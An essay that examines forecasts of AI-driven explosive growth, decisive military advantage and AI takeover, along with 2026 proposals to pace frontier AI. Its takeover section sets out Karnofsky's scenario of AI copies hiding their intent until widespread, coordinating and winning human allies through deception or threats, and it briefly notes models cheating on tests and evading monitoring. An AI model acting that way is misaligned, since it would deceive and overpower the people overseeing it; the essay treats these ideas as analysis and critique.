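| Korinek and Suh | Machines do every task and people invest 56% of output | 18% a year |
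| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | AI continues past automation | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve as computers have | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| *GATE* | The computing power that full automation takes | Depends on the user's settings |
| Binder | Robots do all industrial work and industry reinvests everything | Physical output doubles about every year |

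Inference Magazine expects AI to add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth, probably towards the lower end. Its model covers the near-term automation of cognitive tasks and doesn't assume that robots replace all other workers.

O'Neill and colleagues say that forecasts differ so widely mainly because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) puts more weight on disagreement about bottlenecks. Both explanations are partly right. Low forecasts that assume the AI of 2023 are of little use for predicting the effects of AGI, but Jones and Tonetti consider full automation and still get a slow acceleration in their main case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation sooner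 than Jones does. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) agrees that growth would speed up once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links. The dispute is therefore more about when, if ever, machines will do the last few per cent of the work than about economics.

### Past growth modes

Aschenbrenner supports the forecast of 30% annual growth with a historical precedent as well as models. The economist Robin Hanson described the world economy's history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the one before.

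| Growth mode | When it began to dominate | Time for the world economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Science and commerce | 1730 | 58 years |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years |

The table is good evidence against the idea that growth must stay at 2% or 3% a year. A farmer in 1700 who assumed that the economy would always take centuries to double would have been badly wrong.

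It is much less useful for predicting the next rate. The move to farming made growth about 270 times as fast, the move to science and commerce about 15 times and the move to industry about four times. Those ratios would cut today's doubling time of 15 years to three weeks, one year or four years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 20% a year, less than Aschenbrenner's 30%. The jumps have also been getting smaller, which would point to the slow end of that range if three jumps were enough to establish a trend.

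The timing of the next growth mode is also unclear. By these dates, the economy doubled about nine times under hunting, seven or eight times under farming and only three times under science and commerce. It has doubled about eight times under industry. A new mode could be due, overdue or far off, and estimates of output thousands of years ago are rough.

The historical precedent is stronger with an explanation of why growth sped up. For most of history, more food allowed more people, and more people had more ideas, which produced more food. Growth sped up until around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children and this loop weakened. AI and robots could restore it, because an economy can build more of them whenever it produces more. But this argument, like the growth models, depends on machines replacing people, so history adds little independent support.

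More recent technologies suggest slower change. Inference Magazine reports that the steam engine added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth for 20 years and 0.38 for the next 20. The machine most closely associated with the Industrial Revolution therefore raised productivity by about 12% in 40 years. Steam engines still needed people to run them, so they are a fair comparison for AI only if it is used as a tool rather than as a worker.

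The forecast growth rate of 30% a year is about twice the highest rate China has reached. China grew by about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years, largely by adopting technology that other countries already had, and with a workforce that people had to raise and educate. No large economy has grown at anything near 30%, but it is a smaller leap than it seems to people in a rich country growing at 2%.

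### What the figures for 2026 can show

The American economy grew by about 1.1% in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 4.3%, partly because companies were building AI infrastructure.

Building a data centre adds to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, even if the AI inside later turns out to be useless. Growth from this construction is therefore evidence that companies expect a lot from AI, but only weak evidence that AI is already making the economy more productive.

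Output per hour of work is a better measure of that. In the third quarter it was 2.1% higher than a year before, close to its average growth since the Second World War. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, productivity should be growing much faster.

Forecasts of explosive growth assume machines that can do nearly all work, which the AI and robots of 2026 can't. Without such machines, both camps would expect ordinary productivity growth. Even sustained growth of 5% wouldn't show which camp is right, since it would fit both Inference Magazine's modest forecast and the first years of Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario. A large rise in the share of output that goes into robots and automated factories would be more informative, because nearly every route to explosive growth requires it.

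GDP could also fail to reflect much of an industrial explosion, because statisticians weight each product by how much people spend on it. If goods that make up 20% of spending double in quantity within a year, GDP rises by about 15%. If their prices then fall so far that they make up only 5% of spending, another doubling adds less than 4%. For this reason, Binder measures physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP.

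Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that statistics would hide explosive growth. They cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014, and they expect statistical agencies to adapt. This addresses the worry that agencies would fail to count new products, but growth statistics also weight each product by its share of spending. An economy could therefore double its output of machines every year while its measured growth stayed below 30%, if most of its spending went on housing in popular places, personal care and other things the machines had not made abundant.

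## Military power and human control

Growth on this scale would also change who holds power, because armies depend on technology and industry. The last step of Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore also a claim about two catastrophic risks. A government, a company or a small group could use the most advanced AI to overpower everyone else, or the AI systems could act together against humanity and win.

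Training AI to follow its owner's orders more reliably reduces the risk that it will seize power for itself, which would require disobeying them. But it may increase the risk that people will use AI to seize power, because they can do so only if it obeys them.

### A decisive advantage

A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to defeat or disarm every rival. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares an army without superintelligence to a nineteenth-century brigade of horses and bayonets facing a modern force. He thinks whoever controls a superintelligence could quite possibly overthrow the American government, even without robots, by hacking, persuading generals and voters, and outcompeting whole countries economically.

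Aschenbrenner compares the jump from AGI to superintelligence to the jump from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which made a single bomb a thousand times more powerful within seven years. But the history of nuclear weapons shows that a country can have a military lead without gaining control over its rivals. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet its monopoly never gave it control over the Soviet Union. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets tested one of similar design three years later.

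### The Spanish conquests

Aschenbrenner also points out that Cortés conquered the Aztec empire of several million people with about 500 Spaniards, and that Pizarro conquered the Incas with about 300. He attributes both conquests to the Spaniards' technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning", but does not mention disease.

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed much of the population of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, including the emperor, before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro's invasion, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the throne.

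The Spaniards didn't take Tenochtitlan by themselves either. The Aztecs drove them out in June 1520 and killed hundreds of them. When Cortés came back the next year, he had tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the besieging army.

Disease weakens the analogy because it gave the Spaniards a devastating advantage that had nothing to do with their intelligence. Their alliances partly support the analogy by showing that a small group can defeat an empire by exploiting its divisions, which an AI could also try to do. But the Tlaxcalans already wanted to defeat the Aztecs, so the Spaniards' cunning worked because there was an existing conflict to exploit.

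Famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida with much the same weapons as Cortés had, and only four of them survived.

### From thought to force

A country has to manufacture a better weapon before the design can help it win a war. Even if output grew as fast as America's wartime production of fighter planes, a thousandfold increase would take almost seven years. Robots that build factories could eventually remove the need for workers, but a country would first have to build the robots. Meanwhile, a rival with more factories could make a worse weapon in larger numbers.

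Disarming a rival is especially hard if it has nuclear weapons. If a surprise attack disables 99% of a rival's 200 warheads, two are left, and each could destroy a city. The attacker would need to be nearly certain of success without having rehearsed against the real target.

Hacking is the best candidate for turning thought directly into military force, because it needs no factories or territory. But here too, attackers can't be sure of success, and defenders can use their own AI to find and repair flaws first. Some military equipment also isn't connected to any network an outsider could reach.

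How much rivals' AI helps them depends on how far behind they are. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. Armies today often differ by that much without one being able to disarm the other. A three-year lead would be worth 30 years, which is much closer to Aschenbrenner's comparison. But rivals might not wait for the gap to grow that large. A government that expects to be helpless next year has a reason to attack before then, and data centres are large, fixed targets. The belief that AI will bring a decisive advantage could therefore cause a war even if the belief is false.

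### Whether numbers alone would be enough

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and assumes that it arrives around 2036 and takes far more computation to train than to run. He estimates that the computation used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

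The copies could then earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming even if the attackers had no bodies here and were no cleverer than we are.

His figure is higher than Li's estimate that the chips shipped through 2027 could run at most 171 million of the strongest agents. More importantly, the copies would run on computers that people own and can switch off, unlike people on another planet, who would own their planet. Karnofsky replies that the copies could behave well until they were spread throughout the economy, and could recruit human allies to hold property and servers for them. He compares this to a revolution, in which people mostly hold back until they see a chance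 to win together.

That reply depends on secrecy and coordination. If a plot needed a million copies, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving it away, the chance of exposure would be 63%. But copies of one model might not act independently. They could all keep quiet for the same reason, or they could all refuse to take part. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, one model reported the faulty test every time it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

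Rival AI systems owned by different companies and governments would help keep any one human group from taking over. Karnofsky doubts that having rival systems would protect people from the AIs themselves, because if the systems coordinated, the outcome would depend on the total strength of AI compared with that of people. Cooperation between models from different developers, trained in different ways, is therefore one of the most demanding assumptions in his argument.

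None of this shows that an AI would want power, as Karnofsky acknowledges. He asks readers to assume that the systems are trying to overthrow humanity. He thinks the ability alone is reason to worry, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried. But most armies could overthrow their governments, and most don't, because officers, laws and loyalties make a coup unlikely. If AI systems had the same ability, much would depend on whether developers could give them equally dependable restraints, which is a separate question.

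### Persuasion

Both routes to power become easier if AI can talk people into helping. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could win allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once the systems were in charge. Recruiting is risky, though, because anyone who refuses can report the attempt.

How persuasive an AI would have to be depends on whom it needs to persuade. A one-percentage-point shift in opinion could decide a close election if it carried over to votes. Persuading a general to join a coup is much harder, because the general could be killed and the coup would need other officers to agree. The people an AI tries to persuade may also have AI advisers arguing the other side.

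### Events that outrun institutions

Fast technological change could cause a disaster even if no AI or person tried to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

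The danger comes from technology speeding up while people stay as slow as they are now. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the twentieth century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If a parliament took two years to pass a law, it would be responding to technology that was out of date by 20 years of progress at the normal rate.

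AI advisers could help officials understand events sooner. They could do less to speed up elections, court cases and treaty negotiations, which are slow partly because many people have to agree. The danger that government falls behind also depends on much weaker assumptions than a military takeover does, since it requires only that technology speed up much more than government.

### Proposals to slow the pace

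By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies were asking for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei argued that companies had to improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that includes outside testing and a waiting period. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

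The proposal adds a delay to each round of AI improving AI, giving evaluators time to examine each model before it is used to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much delay these waits would cause.

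| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Both sets of estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

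Critics say the plan is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares the companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

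They disagree mainly about how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely. If a few extra months were enough, one country could slow down for that long without losing its lead. Lifland thinks it would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by one country would only change which country took the risk.

### Measuring how far AI exceeds people

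In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

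Such limits need a measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from an enormous body of text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability p, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often report the logarithm of the perplexity instead and call it the loss.

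Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, although GPT-4.5 is the weaker model. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply.

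Kaplan's next objection is that companies could worsen a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

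A limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. He would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit as part of a larger system, but they warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held. If someone then broke or relaxed it, AI could advance very quickly. Perplexity also has a more basic weakness for OpenAI's purpose, because nobody has worked out what score would correspond to being twice as capable as people.

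David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). This means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example through rules only large companies can afford to follow. The charge is more plausible for audits and risk assessments, which cost small companies proportionally more, than for limits on capability, which would hold back the leaders first and let others catch up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that following the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably not ask for either.
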